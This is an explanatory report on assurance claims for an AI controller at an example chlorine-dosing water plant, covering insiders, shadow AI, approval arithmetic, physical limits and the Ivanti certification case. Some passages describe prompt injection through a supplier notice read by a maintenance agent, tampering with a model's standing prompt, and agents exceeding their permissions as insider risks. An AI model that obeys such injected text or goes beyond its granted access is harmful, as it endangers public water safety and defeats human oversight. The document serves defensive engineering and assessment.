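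In the case closest to the example plant, the tampering required no computer. On the evening of 29 November 2022, Robert Bullock entered a pumping station in Stoughton, Massachusetts, and turned off the pump that adds chlorine, and insufficiently disinfected water entered the supply (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Former Stoughton Water Department Employee Sentenced for Tampering With Drinking Water*, 2025). Prosecutors asked for a year and a day in prison, but the judge imposed about one day, already served, and three years of supervised release. The U.S. Attorney's Office calls Bullock a former employee but doesn't state whether he still worked there that night. Either way, an assessor whose claim covers underdosing of chlorine needs to know who has keys to the pumping station.

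### What AI adds

An AI controller increases the number of people who can change the dose. At the water plant, they include anyone who can edit the historian's records, choose which records the vendor trains on, or relax the test a new model has to pass, even if they are not among the twelve people with control access. When the dose later changes, the control log shows only an automatic adjustment and does not identify anyone.

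Changing an alarm threshold is a less noticeable form of misuse. If someone raises the level at which the controller alerts an operator from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L, nothing happens that day, but the plant loses a warning it may need later. The equivalent in a language-model assistant is changing the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. One added sentence telling the model to treat high chlorine readings as sensor faults could alter the advice every operator gets.

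CISA updated its guide to insider threats in September 2026, but accounts of its AI content differ. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports a warning that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Infosecurity Magazine describes the new material as covering only AI used to manipulate or deceive people. Security Today also reports that insider incidents take an average of 81 days to contain, according to research cited in the guide. If containment took that long at the water plant, the plant would install two or three new models before containing a case of altered records.

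Where the AI only recommends a dose, a malicious operator can wait for a harmful recommendation, approve it and blame the AI. An investigator would struggle to distinguish this from carelessness, particularly if operators approve nearly every recommendation. The AI's recommendation and the operator's approval do not amount to two-person approval, because one person can control both steps by altering the training records and then approving the resulting recommendation.

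AI agents further complicate the meaning of "insider" because they hold their own credentials. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, told SecureWorld that organisations are giving agents broad and often persistent permissions, and that agents can exceed their intended scope without any human intending it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations using AI models in high-stakes settings should treat the models themselves as insider risks. The memo is mainly about government agencies and contractors, but its reasoning applies to any agent that holds credentials.

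Suppose the water plant gives a maintenance agent permission to change pump settings. An outsider could then hide instructions in a supplier's notice that the agent reads (prompt injection). If the agent follows them, the outsider has used authorised access without stealing a password. If the agent runs under an engineer's account, the log will record its actions under the engineer's name. When that engineer leaves, someone has to remember to end the agent's access or assign it to a new owner. SecureWorld notes that CISA's updated guide does not cover agents, so a plant that follows the guide closely could still miss all of these problems.

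### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

Employees also bring in AI that nobody has assessed, a practice known as shadow AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of this practice in critical infrastructure. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian organisations: ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications.

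Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early. One participant guessed that 80 or 90% of staff used shadow AI. Most of the use was office work, such as drafting reports, summarising regulations and preparing training materials. But staff had also uploaded engineering drawings to public chatbots, and at one organisation the software for detecting data leaks had been triggered more than 1,300 times in a month. Administrators with elevated permissions were among the users. Participants saw no malice in this use and reported no catastrophic harm.

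Approved software was also a problem. Participants said vendors switched on AI features in products already in use, or changed the underlying model, with little notice. Blocking public AI tools did not fully prevent their use, because staff could photograph a screen and continue on their own phones. Many organisations preferred to monitor use and offer an approved alternative.

The participants reported no unapproved AI agents and no use in safety-critical control. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because senior managers are badly placed to see what happens on a night shift, as Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues partly acknowledge. One participant said that staff had built their own document-search systems, which management discovered only when they wanted to share them. The researchers recruited through professional networks and did not aim for a representative sample, so the study shows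 that shadow AI is common in these organisations but not how common it is elsewhere.

Unapproved AI tools weaken an assurance claim mainly by leaving gaps in the records. If an operator at the water plant photographs an alarm screen, asks a chatbot what to do and follows its advice, the log records only that the operator changed the dose. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call the general problem "assurance erosion", in which an organisation can look compliant while lacking the evidence to show how its staff reached a decision. Few readers would guess that an exclusion for "insider misuse" covers a well-meaning operator with a chatbot, so an assessor who didn't look for unapproved tools should say so separately in the statement.

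### What an assessor can still claim

Five ordinary controls allow an assessor to make limited claims about insiders. Each control needs its own evidence beyond a written policy.

| Control | Evidence it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: people can do only what their job requires | Permissions exported from the equipment and compared with each person's duties | Shared accounts; permissions that people keep after changing jobs |
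| Two-person approval | Failed attempts to change the dose with one account, from every screen and at the PLC | Collusion; approval without reading; one person who knows both passwords |
| Separation of duties: different people do different steps | A map of who can edit records, start training and release a model | Holiday cover; administrators who can give themselves any role |
| Tamper-evident logs | A test in which someone alters an old entry and the check reveals it | Shared accounts; logs that nobody reads; an administrator who stops the logging |
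| Prompt removal of access | The payroll's list of leavers, plus contractors and agents, compared with live accounts | Shared passwords; undocumented modems; code planted earlier |

Two-person approval and separation of duties are easy to confuse. Two-person approval requires two people to agree to the same action, such as a new dose. Separation of duties divides a process between people, so that the person who corrects historian records can't also release the model trained on them. The water plant needs both, because approving dose changes doesn't protect against altered training data.

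Each entry in a tamper-evident log usually includes a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it, so changing an old entry means the later codes no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so somebody else has to keep a copy of the latest one. Even a perfect log cannot prevent an overdose by itself, so it supports a claim about prevention only if an alert reaches someone in time to act. At Maroochy, the equipment recorded too little even to diagnose the faults properly.

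Shared accounts defeat or weaken every control in the table. They are also easy to find, so they are a good place for an assessor to start.

### The arithmetic of a second approver

Two-person approval looks extremely strong on paper. Suppose each person with control access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. This figure, like the others in this calculation, is invented. If a second person has to approve the change, and that person is equally and independently likely to misuse access, the chance that both do so is

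0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

But the second person doesn't have to be malicious. They might be a friend of the first, be afraid of them, or approve requests without reading them. If the chance of any of these is 5%, the result is

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

That is 50 times worse than the first answer, but still 20 times better than having no second approver. The 5% matters far more than the second person's 1 in 1,000. The two people may also share a manager, a pay dispute or a workstation that stores both passwords, any of which makes their approvals less independent.

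The water plant has twelve people who could start a harmful change, so the figures for the whole plant are higher:

| Arrangement, with invented inputs | Chance of successful misuse in a year |
|---|---|
| Any of the twelve can act alone | 1 in 84 |
| Second approver, fully independent | 1 in 83,000 |
| Second approver assigned by the rota, 5% chance of failure | 1 in 1,700 |
| Requester chooses the approver | 1 in 190 |
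| Four people with access instead of twelve, approver assigned | 1 in 5,000 |

The row in which the requester chooses the approver assumes that one colleague in twenty would approve anything. The chance that at least one of the eleven others would do so is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%, and people who work together tend to know who approves requests without checking them. A second approver therefore removes only a little over half of the risk. Assigning the approver by rota takes almost no effort and, on these figures, cuts the remaining risk from about 43% to 5%.

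If the 5% comes from occasional inattention instead, a requester can keep asking. After 14 requests, the chance that at least one has got through passes 50%. A refused request should therefore trigger an alert to a supervisor.

Evidence for these inputs is very uneven. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly rate of misuse is below 1 in 1,000 per person would take about 3,000 person-years without an incident, or 250 years at a plant with twelve users, so no assessor should put that rate in a claim. Unread approval is much easier to measure. The plant could mix 59 obviously wrong requests with the real ones it sends to approvers, and block the test requests from reaching the pump. If approvers refuse all 59, the rate of unread approval is probably below 5%, by the same arithmetic that applies to failed attacks. The test does not measure collusion, because two people who planned an overdose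 would refuse the test requests like everyone else.

### Excluding insiders or designing for one

Assessors have respectable reasons to leave insiders out of assurance claims. The rate of misuse at a single plant is unknowable, as the 250-year figure shows. Judging whether employees are trustworthy involves vetting, privacy and employment law, which most assessors of control systems know little about. A small waterworks may have only one operator on duty at night, so a rule that requires two people could delay the response to an emergency.

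Nuclear regulators face the same uncertainty, yet they tell plants to resist an attacker who has inside help, known as the design basis threat. eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists opening doors and disabling alarms as examples of what the insider might do. The US regulator, NRC, expects physical protection to work against this threat "with high assurance". NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* cites the regulator's guidance on running an insider mitigation programme as an acceptable approach.

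Although a waterworks can't copy the guards, its assessor can make the same assumption, that one of the twelve is hostile, without guessing which, and work out what that person could do alone. This requires no vetting or probability estimate, only a list of permissions, some attempts to break the approval rule and perhaps two days. Since it takes so little work, a blanket exclusion of insiders is hard to defend for a system that doses drinking water.

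An operator working alone at night has no colleague on site to approve a dose change, but the plant can solve this problem. It could let one person return the dose to the normal 1 mg/L at any time, and require a second approval, by phone if necessary, for any other value. An operator dealing with a burst main would then lose a few minutes waiting for a colleague to answer. The waterworks has to weigh that delay against the risk of misuse.

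With those controls in place and tested, the assessor could claim that no single person with control access can move the dose away from 1 mg/L through the control system. The exclusion would shrink to collusion and approvals given unread, and the assessor could report the test result for unread approvals. The claim would not cover altered training records unless the plant had also separated those duties. It also would not cover someone with a key to the pump room, as at Stoughton, so the assessor would have to examine who holds the keys or name the person responsible for them.

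## Limiting the harm when the attack path is unknown

A consequence-bounded claim states that physical harm will stay below a given limit whatever an attacker does to the AI or its network. The waterworks can't rule out that someone will get into its dosing controller, but it may be able to show that the chlorine dose will stay at or below 4 mg/L whoever gets in, because the pump can deliver only so much chlorine. Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory that developed much of the method for supporting such claims, starts by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network they target.

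A consequence-bounded claim partly covers each of the cases that assurance claims usually exclude. If an unknown attack path ends in a command to the pump, the pump's mechanics limit the result just as they would for a known path. They also limit the result when an operator with a valid password raises the dose, or when a bad model arrives from the vendor's server.

The pump's limit doesn't prevent every overdose. Someone who alters an order on the stores computer, so that a stronger chlorine solution arrives, can get around the limit without touching the control system. An insider can tamper with the pump by hand. A fault outside the system boundary can also cut the flow of water, which raises the dose even when the pump is working normally.

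### How much chlorine the pump can add

The dose is the chlorine delivered each hour divided by the water that passes in that hour. The pump can deliver at most 3 kilograms, or 3,000 grams, so

highest dose (mg/L) = 3,000 ÷ flow (cubic metres an hour)

The dose stays at or below 4 mg/L only if the flow is at least 750 (3,000 ÷ 4). At a flow of 500 the dose could reach 6 mg/L, and as the flow approaches zero, the pipe contains almost undiluted chlorine solution. A limit on the pump therefore caps the dose only if the flow also stays above a minimum.

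A low-flow trip is a flow switch that cuts the dosing pump's power, through its own wiring, when the flow drops too far. For the waterworks, this is safer than making "flow stays at or above 750" an assumption with a named owner. An intruder who controls the dosing may also be able to slow the pumps that bring in raw water, and the assumption would then fail during the attack it was meant to cover.

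The trip has to act before the flow reaches 750. Suppose the switch can read up to 5% high and takes 3 seconds to act, and the flow can fall by 10 cubic metres an hour every second. The setting then needs to be at least

(750 + 3 × 10) × 1.05 ≈ 819

or 820 in round numbers. The plant's normal range starts at 900, which a switch reading 5% low would show as 855, so the trip shouldn't interrupt normal running. If the flow can fall faster than that, the plant needs a higher setting or a quicker switch. The trip also needs its own flow sensor. If it shared the PLC's flow meter and that meter stuck at 1,000, the trip would never act.

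The limit of 3 kilograms an hour depends on the strength of the solution, because the pump's mechanics limit only the volume it can deliver. Suppose the pump can move at most 30 litres an hour and each litre holds 100 grams of chlorine. If a delivery arrives with 150 grams per litre, the maximum rises to 4.5 kilograms an hour, and the dose can reach 4.5 mg/L at normal flow. The case against an overdose therefore relies partly on the stores manager's test of each delivery.

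A smaller pump would help. If it delivers at most 2 kilograms an hour, the dose stays at or below 4 mg/L as long as the flow is at least 500 cubic metres an hour. But at a flow of 1,100, the dose can't exceed 1.8 mg/L, and an operator might need 2 mg/L after a burst main.

None of these measures protects against under-dosing. The pump can always deliver no chlorine, and the low-flow trip makes under-dosing worse, because any water that passes after it acts gets no chlorine. The trip should therefore also close the valve on the plant's treated-water outlet. A separate chlorine analyser could close the same valve whenever the dose falls below 0.5 mg/L. If the water then spends half an hour in a 500-cubic-metre tank before it reaches the valve, the analyser and valve have somewhat less than half an hour to act, because water mixes in the tank and some of it gets through early. If the valve closes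 in time, nobody drinks under-treated water, but the supply stops.

Someone with tools could also fit a larger pump head or bridge the contacts of the flow switch. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, similarly concede that when motor drives are configured with physical switches instead of software, controlling access to the switches helps but is "not fool-proof". A lock, a tamper seal and regular inspection would make it harder to alter the equipment unnoticed. Even so, the waterworks can claim only that nobody can exceed 4 mg/L *through the control system*.

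### Starting from the consequence

The pump calculation was easy because the harm was already known, but most plants first have to identify their worst outcomes. Cyber-informed engineering is Idaho National Laboratory's general framework for designing equipment so that digital failures and attacks can't cause unacceptable physical harm. Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) is a four-phase procedure for applying this approach to an organisation's most serious events.

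In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) begin by assuming that the attacker already has physical access, every password, a good understanding of the process, and whatever equipment and expertise the attack needs. The analysis doesn't consider how the attacker got in, so it doesn't need to treat unknown attack paths and insiders separately. It also doesn't estimate the likelihood of an attack.

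The team sets a threshold for serious harm and lists events that would cross it, drawing on past accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks. It drops events that nobody could cause by digital means and scores the rest on criteria such as safety, duration and cost, typically with 0 for no effect and 1, 3 or 5 for low, medium or high. At the water plant, an overdose and an under-dose would both score highly.

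In the second phase, the team maps the systems behind each event and looks for "unverified trust", such as a PLC that accepts any dose the controller requests, or a plant that installs any model the vendor sends. In the third phase, the team works out what an attacker would have to know and control to cause the event.

The last phase of CCE looks for ways to prevent the event. Miller and Freeman (2020), in *CCE Phase 4*, distinguish protections, which make the event impossible by digital means, from mitigations, which help people detect it, respond to it or recover from it. In their example of a protection, a PLC-controlled pump could overfill a tank, but a separate float switch physically disconnects the pump's power when the tank is full. An attacker therefore can't cause an overfill "by cyber means alone".

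That phrase is narrower than the starting assumption. The attacker in the first phase has physical access and could bypass the float switch. A team may therefore complete all four phases without protecting against a hostile person in the pump room, even though it considered one. An assessor shouldn't assume that the protection can withstand every attacker the starting assumption covers.

The boundary problem can also return, because Freeman and colleagues let an organisation leave out things it doesn't control, such as water or other utilities. In the dosing system, the raw water supply determines the flow, so leaving it out would hide the condition on which the 4 mg/L limit depends.

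The procedure also applies to existing plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, written with the consultancy West Yost Associates, covers retrofits. It starts with the existing system's functions and digital equipment, then moves to consequences and remedies.

### Checking an existing hazard analysis for attacks

Many plants already list their worst outcomes in a process hazard analysis. In one common form, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through the process and ask what would happen under conditions such as no flow or high pressure, and which safeguards would prevent harm.

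These studies mostly assume that things fail by chance, but an attacker can make several things fail at once. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, point out that analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent failures because the combined probability is low. Analysts may also dismiss the failure of a very dependable safeguard as unrealistic.

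Some invented figures for the water plant show how much this matters. Suppose the controller requests a dangerous dose once in ten years, the PLC fails to reject it one time in 100, and the operator misses the alarm one time in ten. The expected frequency of harm is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

An intruder who can reach the controller, the PLC and the operator's screen can defeat all three at once. Harm is then as frequent as such intrusions, and nobody knows how frequent they are.

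In a security review, the reviewer goes back through each scenario and checks whether someone could deliberately cause the initial fault and also disable every safeguard against it. If so, the scenario needs at least one safeguard that no digital command can defeat. The reviewer has to trace each safeguard's sensors, wiring, software and passwords, because two safeguards listed separately on the worksheet may be functions of the same PLC.

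Unlike a search for attack paths, the review doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the path through the historian, because "too much chlorine" is on the worksheet whatever the cause. But the review can have the same gaps as the original study. Reviewers should ask for the scenarios that the engineers discarded as too improbable, since an attacker could cause some of them on purpose.

### Limits enforced by design and limits learned by the model

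If a vendor says the controller "cannot" overdose the water, "cannot" could mean several things. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and produced a taxonomy of the claims in AI safety cases. When a claim rests on something the AI can't do, they distinguish control-based limits, which come from the design around the model, from intrinsic limits, which come from the model's own behaviour.

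One of their control-based examples is a system that "cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment". The water plant can't make that claim, because its controller sets the dose directly. A plant that uses AI only for advice could make it and support it by showing that the AI has no connection to the equipment. An example of an intrinsic limit is training that keeps a model from starting tasks without a human instruction.

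Lee and colleagues count a software filter around the model as control-based. That is sensible for their purpose, but it puts a filter in the same group as a pump that is too small to cause harm. An assessor at a plant also needs to know who could remove each limit:

| Possible limit at the water plant | Type | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model not to request more than 1.5 mg/L | Intrinsic | The next retraining, or an unusual input |
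| The vendor's software blocks higher requests | Control-based | A vendor update, or an intruder on the controller |
| The PLC rejects higher requests | Control-based | Anyone who can change the PLC's settings |
| The pump can't deliver more than 3 kilograms an hour | Control-based | Someone with tools, or a stronger chlorine solution |

The two limits also need different evidence. An assessor can support the intrinsic limit only by testing the model's behaviour. It is hard to draw conclusions from failed attacks, and the tests must be repeated for each new model. An engineer can measure the pump's maximum output in an afternoon, and the result holds whichever model is used.

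A vendor might call any of the first three limits a guardrail. In announcing a paper on AI guardrails, the University of York (*New white paper*, 2024) asks whether the idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Safety engineers have long ranked controls by strength, and *Engineering-In Cybersecurity* (Wright and Sachs, 2023) applies that ranking to digital risks. From strongest to weakest, the options are to eliminate the possibility of harm, substitute something less dangerous, add an engineered control, rely on a rule or procedure, and protect people from the effects.

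At the water plant, removing the AI's control over the dose would eliminate the risk from the AI, and the low-flow trip is an engineered control. The vendor's filter acts automatically, as an engineered control does, but it depends on a digital mechanism, which Wright and Sachs rule out for engineered controls. The model's trained restraint resembles a rule that staff usually follow, so it probably ranks no higher than a procedure.

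Even the term "engineered control" needs checking, because it can cover algorithms as well as physical controls. In its summary of *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a database of such controls, Idaho National Laboratory describes them as acting at "the physical and algorithmic levels". An algorithm that rejects sudden changes in dose is useful against false sensor readings but, as Lampe and Gold acknowledge, is no use once an intruder has rewritten the PLC's program.

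### What must be independent of what

A safeguard limits the harm only if the attacker can't disable it along with the system it guards. An assessor can test this directly, preferably during a planned shutdown or with the treated water going to waste:

| Safeguard | Must work without | A test at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instrumented system, such as the low-flow trip | The AI, the PLC, their sensors and their passwords | Run the pump with the controller and PLC disconnected, lower the flow, and check that the pump loses power |
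| Runtime monitor | The model and the sensors it uses | Give the controller a false chlorine reading and check that the monitor still has the true one |
| Simpler controller | The model, its computer and the vendor's cloud | Switch off the AI, unplug the vendor's link and run the plant for a day |
| Mechanical limit | Any signal or software setting | Command the pump to its maximum and measure what comes out |
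| Manual operation | The network and the operator screens | Have someone from the night rota run a shift by hand |

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valve or switch, and its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Standards grade its functions from safety integrity level 1 to level 4, according to how much they must reduce the risk. These levels mostly address random failures. But an intruder may reach the safety controllers, as in the Triton attack, and reprogram a device that would fail by chance one time in 100 so that it fails every time. Keeping the safety system separate from the AI therefore isn't enough if both are reachable from the same network. A simple switch with no software avoids this problem because it can't be reprogrammed.

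Lampe and Gold describe three ways to add a physical mechanism to a control loop. It can replace the digital logic, as a fixed-speed dosing pump would. It can work alongside the digital logic, for example by allowing the pump to run only when both the PLC and a flow switch permit it. Or it can enforce an outer boundary and otherwise leave the digital system in control. The low-flow trip is the third type, which suits the waterworks because the AI can still adjust the dose in normal conditions.

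A runtime monitor checks the AI's requests and the state of the process, and hands control to a simpler controller when either leaves a set range. At the water plant, the simpler controller could set the dose by multiplying the flow by 1 gram per cubic metre. It would ignore changes in the water's chemistry, so it would probably dose less well than the AI on most days, but an engineer can check how it behaves in every case.

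Lee and colleagues use the term "envelope-constrained claim" for the claim that a system is safe within a validated range and moves to a safe state outside it. They found that at most about a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked their claims to monitoring during operation, so there are few examples to follow. CISA advises plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI when writing their safety and incident procedures.

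CISA also warns that adding AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and the handover between the AI and the simpler controller could easily be one. A noisy sensor could make control pass back and forth every few seconds, so a person should decide when the AI resumes. A stuck flow meter is worse because it gives false readings to both the simpler controller and the AI. The monitor needs a second measurement of flow to detect the fault.

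A "manual" button on the operator's screen sends its command through the PLC, so whoever controls the PLC also controls manual mode. A hand/off/auto switch on the pump's panel avoids this. Lampe and Gold recommend regular drills in running equipment locally, with written procedures. Drills should use whoever is on shift that day, because the only engineer who remembers how the plant ran before the AI was installed may be away during an attack.

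### Detecting an attack in time to recover

Monitors and manual operation work only if they take effect while the process can still recover. *RISK* (Abbas, Wang and Xu, September 2026) examined how often detection comes too late.

The researchers' software takes as input a plant's control programs, alarm rules, recovery procedures and operating records. A language model proposes scenarios in which an attacker uses up the margin for recovery before an alarm sounds, and the software runs them on virtual PLCs. The researchers then confirmed the results on three test beds with real PLCs: a miniature factory, a simulated chemical plant and a simulated water-treatment plant. The attacker had only remote access, couldn't alter the alarms or the recovery procedures, and lost access once detected.

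It was too late to recover in 392 of 517 scenarios (76%). The recovery steps failed to restore the process in time in 222 of these and contributed to a second hazard in the other 170. The median time left at detection ranged from 5 seconds in the factory to 18 seconds in the chemical plant. Two published attack detectors, added one at a time, acted early enough in only 28% and 20% of the 392 scenarios.

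The software was searching for exactly these cases, so the 76% is not the chance that a real attack would succeed. Two other attack-generation tools, which don't search for them, produced 7% and 8%. The study is better evidence that such cases exist and that ordinary testing rarely finds them.

Abbas and colleagues also strengthened the test beds with measures such as earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment can change, and extra recovery steps. The number of unrecoverable scenarios fell to 111, or 21%. This is encouraging, but the researchers re-ran only the original scenarios, so an attacker who adapted to the stronger set-up might do better than 21%.

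One case from the water-treatment test bed comes down to a few seconds. The tank overflows at a level of 100, and the alarm sounds at 90. By the time recovery began, the level had reached 96 and was rising by 1.5 a second, and the inlet valve took about 3 seconds to close:

96 + 1.5 × 3 = 100.5

The tank overflowed even though the recovery procedure was correct. At that rate, recovery had to begin by 95.5. An assessor can do the same calculation for other alarms. The gap between the alarm level and the harmful level has to exceed the fastest possible rate of rise multiplied by the time from the alarm to the remedy taking effect. An automated agent carried out the recovery steps in these tests. A person would probably be slower, but might also improvise.

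None of the test beds had an independent safety system, so the results provide little evidence about plants that have one. They do show why a mechanical limit is valuable. The pump at the water plant can't exceed 3 mg/L at normal flow even if nobody notices the attack for a week.

The researchers also studied the steam boiler at a commercial fertiliser plant, using a simulation and 12 days of the plant's records. This boiler did have an automatic emergency trip. In the scenario they found, the alarm and recovery procedure worked as intended but too late to keep the water level above the trip point. The trip then shut the boiler down, which prevented further damage but stopped production. The plant's engineers confirmed that the problem was relevant and revised their guidance, partly so that operators would intervene earlier.

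### Loss of supply, common causes and cost

The most serious objection, as the fertiliser case suggests, is that many safeguards make a process safe by stopping it, and at a waterworks stopping the process is itself harmful. An attacker who wants to cut off a town's water only has to trigger the automatic shutdown, and no pump size or relief valve can guarantee that water keeps flowing.

The waterworks can still limit how long the interruption lasts. Suppose it stores treated water, customers use 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and a drill shows that staff can restore production by hand within two hours. If the store always holds at least 2,000 cubic metres, customers shouldn't lose their supply. But an attacker might drain the store first, so the minimum level needs its own protection. The two-hour figure also holds only if the attack damages nothing that takes longer to replace. A drill at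 one site wouldn't reveal a staff shortage in a wider attack. Freeman and colleagues warn that if an attack disables the same type of device across a utility's whole territory, the utility may not have enough staff to repair or replace them all.

Some harms, such as the theft of the historian's records, have no useful physical limit. For these, the waterworks has to rely on what Miller and Freeman call mitigations, and it can't make a consequence-bounded claim.

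Another objection is that safeguards fail together. The low-flow trip and the PLC might share a power supply, or the same contractor might maintain both and make the same mistake twice. Say each fails to prevent an overdose one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, the result is about

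0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or roughly 1 in 900. That is still about nine times better than one safeguard alone, but it is eleven times worse than the independent figure. Different manufacturers, separate power and separate maintenance staff all reduce the shared part. For a trip, losing power should stop the dosing pump, so that this particular failure can't cause an overdose. None of these figures applies to a deliberate attack on both devices, for which the assessor has to show that no single person or network connection can reach both.

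Cost is also a concern. Lampe and Gold note that engineered controls scale poorly, because engineers often design each one for a specific situation. The benefit is also hard to express in money. *CIE Benefits Quantification*, from the research organisation MITRE, warns that even the lack of a common language may make it hard to measure the value of cyber-informed engineering. Changes also bring new risks. The low-flow trip, for example, leaves water undosed. Miller and Freeman advise a cost-benefit analysis and a review of new risks before any change.

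These are good reasons to reserve physical safeguards for the few worst events. But for those events, the comparison should include the work needed to produce evidence. A claim that depends on the model's behaviour needs new tests for each of the twelve models the vendor sends in a year. The pump's maximum output needs measuring again only after someone has worked on the pump, and the flow switch needs a periodic test that probably takes an hour.

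Plants may also get too little credit for such devices. In *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*, a talk published by NIST, Lampe (2026) described a gap in NIST's families of security controls and a need to define engineering controls. An assessor who works only from a cybersecurity checklist could review the controller's passwords thoroughly without checking how much chlorine the pump can deliver.

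## Writing the limits into the statement

*The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (DoD OIG, 2025), an advisory from the US Defense Department's inspector general, concerns a security certificate for Ivanti Connect Secure. Ivanti sells this product as a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach an organisation's network over the internet through an encrypted tunnel. The product passed a Common Criteria evaluation that did not test the VPN.

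The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US branch of Common Criteria. US agencies must choose products for national security systems from NIAP's public list. Under NIAP's rules at the time, the vendor and the laboratory chose which features to test. Ivanti chose the specification for network devices, which covers matters such as administrator logins and software updates, instead of the one for VPNs. This was unusual, since more than 97% of the VPNs on the list had been evaluated against a VPN specification.

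The evaluation was also out of date by the time NIAP issued the certificate. The laboratory searched public records for known flaws in Connect Secure on 5 October 2023 and finished its evaluation report in December. On 10 January 2024, Ivanti disclosed two zero-days. By 1 February it had disclosed four flaws and released two patches. The laboratory searched again on 6 February and retested part of the product with the patches installed. Two days later, Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw. It also issued replacement patches because attackers were still exploiting the earlier flaws. NIAP certified the product on 23 February. Its officials told the inspector general that they hadn't known about the fifth flaw or the replacement patches.

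The NSA itself had issued an emergency directive about the product on 29 January, but the process did not require NIAP to check for directives. In March, CISA disclosed that attackers had used the Ivanti flaws to compromise two of its own systems.

In its *Validation Report for the Ivanti Connect Secure 22.2* (2024), NIAP stated the main limit, that the VPN was outside the evaluation, both near the front and in a list of excluded functions. But the public list, where buyers choose products, didn't show which features the laboratory had tested. The report's reference to Ivanti's own list of exclusions is broken and reads "Error! Reference source not found". Ivanti left the same error in its description of the evaluation.

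Even a customer who read everything could not have been sure whether to switch on the VPN. The validation report allows customers to use the excluded features, but without assurance that they work correctly. NIAP officials, however, told the inspector general that customers were responsible for using only certified features.

### What NIAP changed

The inspector general made six recommendations. NIAP should search for new flaws just before certifying a product, and send the product back for more testing if it finds any. It should also check for directives that prohibit the product, show on the public list which features were tested and which were not, remove the Ivanti products, create a quick way to remove others, and publish the reason for each removal.

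The NSA agreed to all six recommendations, but by September 2025 DoD OIG had closed only the one about a quick way to remove products. Four were agreed but unfinished, and the one about removing the Ivanti products was unresolved. NIAP had removed from the list the versions it certified in February 2024 but kept the newer versions it certified on 27 June 2025.

NIAP had already changed some rules during the audit. Since February 2025, an evaluation has had to include a product's core functionality, meaning "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed", according to the rule as quoted in *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* by the testing company atsec. A May 2025 rule sets out which flaws keep a product off the list and makes certain search terms mandatory, according to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*.

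Yet NIAP's *Validation Report for the Ivanti Connect Secure 22.7R2* (2025) again excludes the VPN, four months after the core-functionality rule. Testing started in October 2024, before the rule, so the rule may not have applied. The laboratory last searched for known flaws on 4 June, 23 days before the certificate was issued, compared with 17 days in 2024.

The NSA promised that NIAP would search again before each certification from 30 September 2025, and would show untested features on the list by February 2026. Buyers should check whether the entry they rely on does show them. For later progress, they could start with DoW OIG (2026), the same office's June 2026 summary of lessons about vulnerabilities and patching. (The department now also uses the name Department of War.)

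### The six parts of a limit

A good limit has six parts. The Ivanti documents contained some of them:

| Part | What to write | In the Ivanti documents |
|---|---|---|
| What is excluded | The feature, people or events that the claim leaves out | The VPN, in the validation report but not on the public list |
| Why | No possible evidence, work nobody paid for, or another party's job | The chosen specification didn't include it; no reason for the choice |
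| What the assessor examined nearby | The closest evidence, with dates | Administrators' logins, encrypted administration, software updates |
| Who carries the remaining risk | A named party who has agreed | Nobody named; NIAP officials later pointed to customers |
| What compensates | Something that still works if the excluded event happens | Nothing listed |
| What ends the claim | An event or date that anyone can recognise | One version only; no date, and no flaw that would end it |

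The order matters because many readers will stop after the first line or two, and they need to know what is missing more than who accepted it.

Readers can see from the nearby evidence how large the gap is. Without that evidence, a buyer of Connect Secure might assume that the laboratory had tested nothing useful, or that its tests of encrypted administration were also evidence about the encrypted VPN.

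When no one has agreed to carry the risk, the assessor should write "Nobody has accepted this risk". That is awkward to show a client, but it is probably the most useful sentence in the document for a plant manager.

The pump's limit would count as a compensating measure against an unknown route into the controller, but an alarm on the controller's own screen wouldn't, because an intruder could switch it off.

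The claim should end on an event that two people would agree had happened. For example, the statement could say, "This claim ends if the vendor publishes a flaw that lets a stranger log in." NSA officials told the inspector general that NIAP had no policy for removing certified products from its list. A NIAP manual did provide for withdrawing a certificate, but only if evidence "conclusively demonstrates" that the product no longer meets the criteria, which people can dispute for a long time. The February 2024 versions were still listed more than 14 months after the inspector general's office raised the problem.

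### Limits beside the claim

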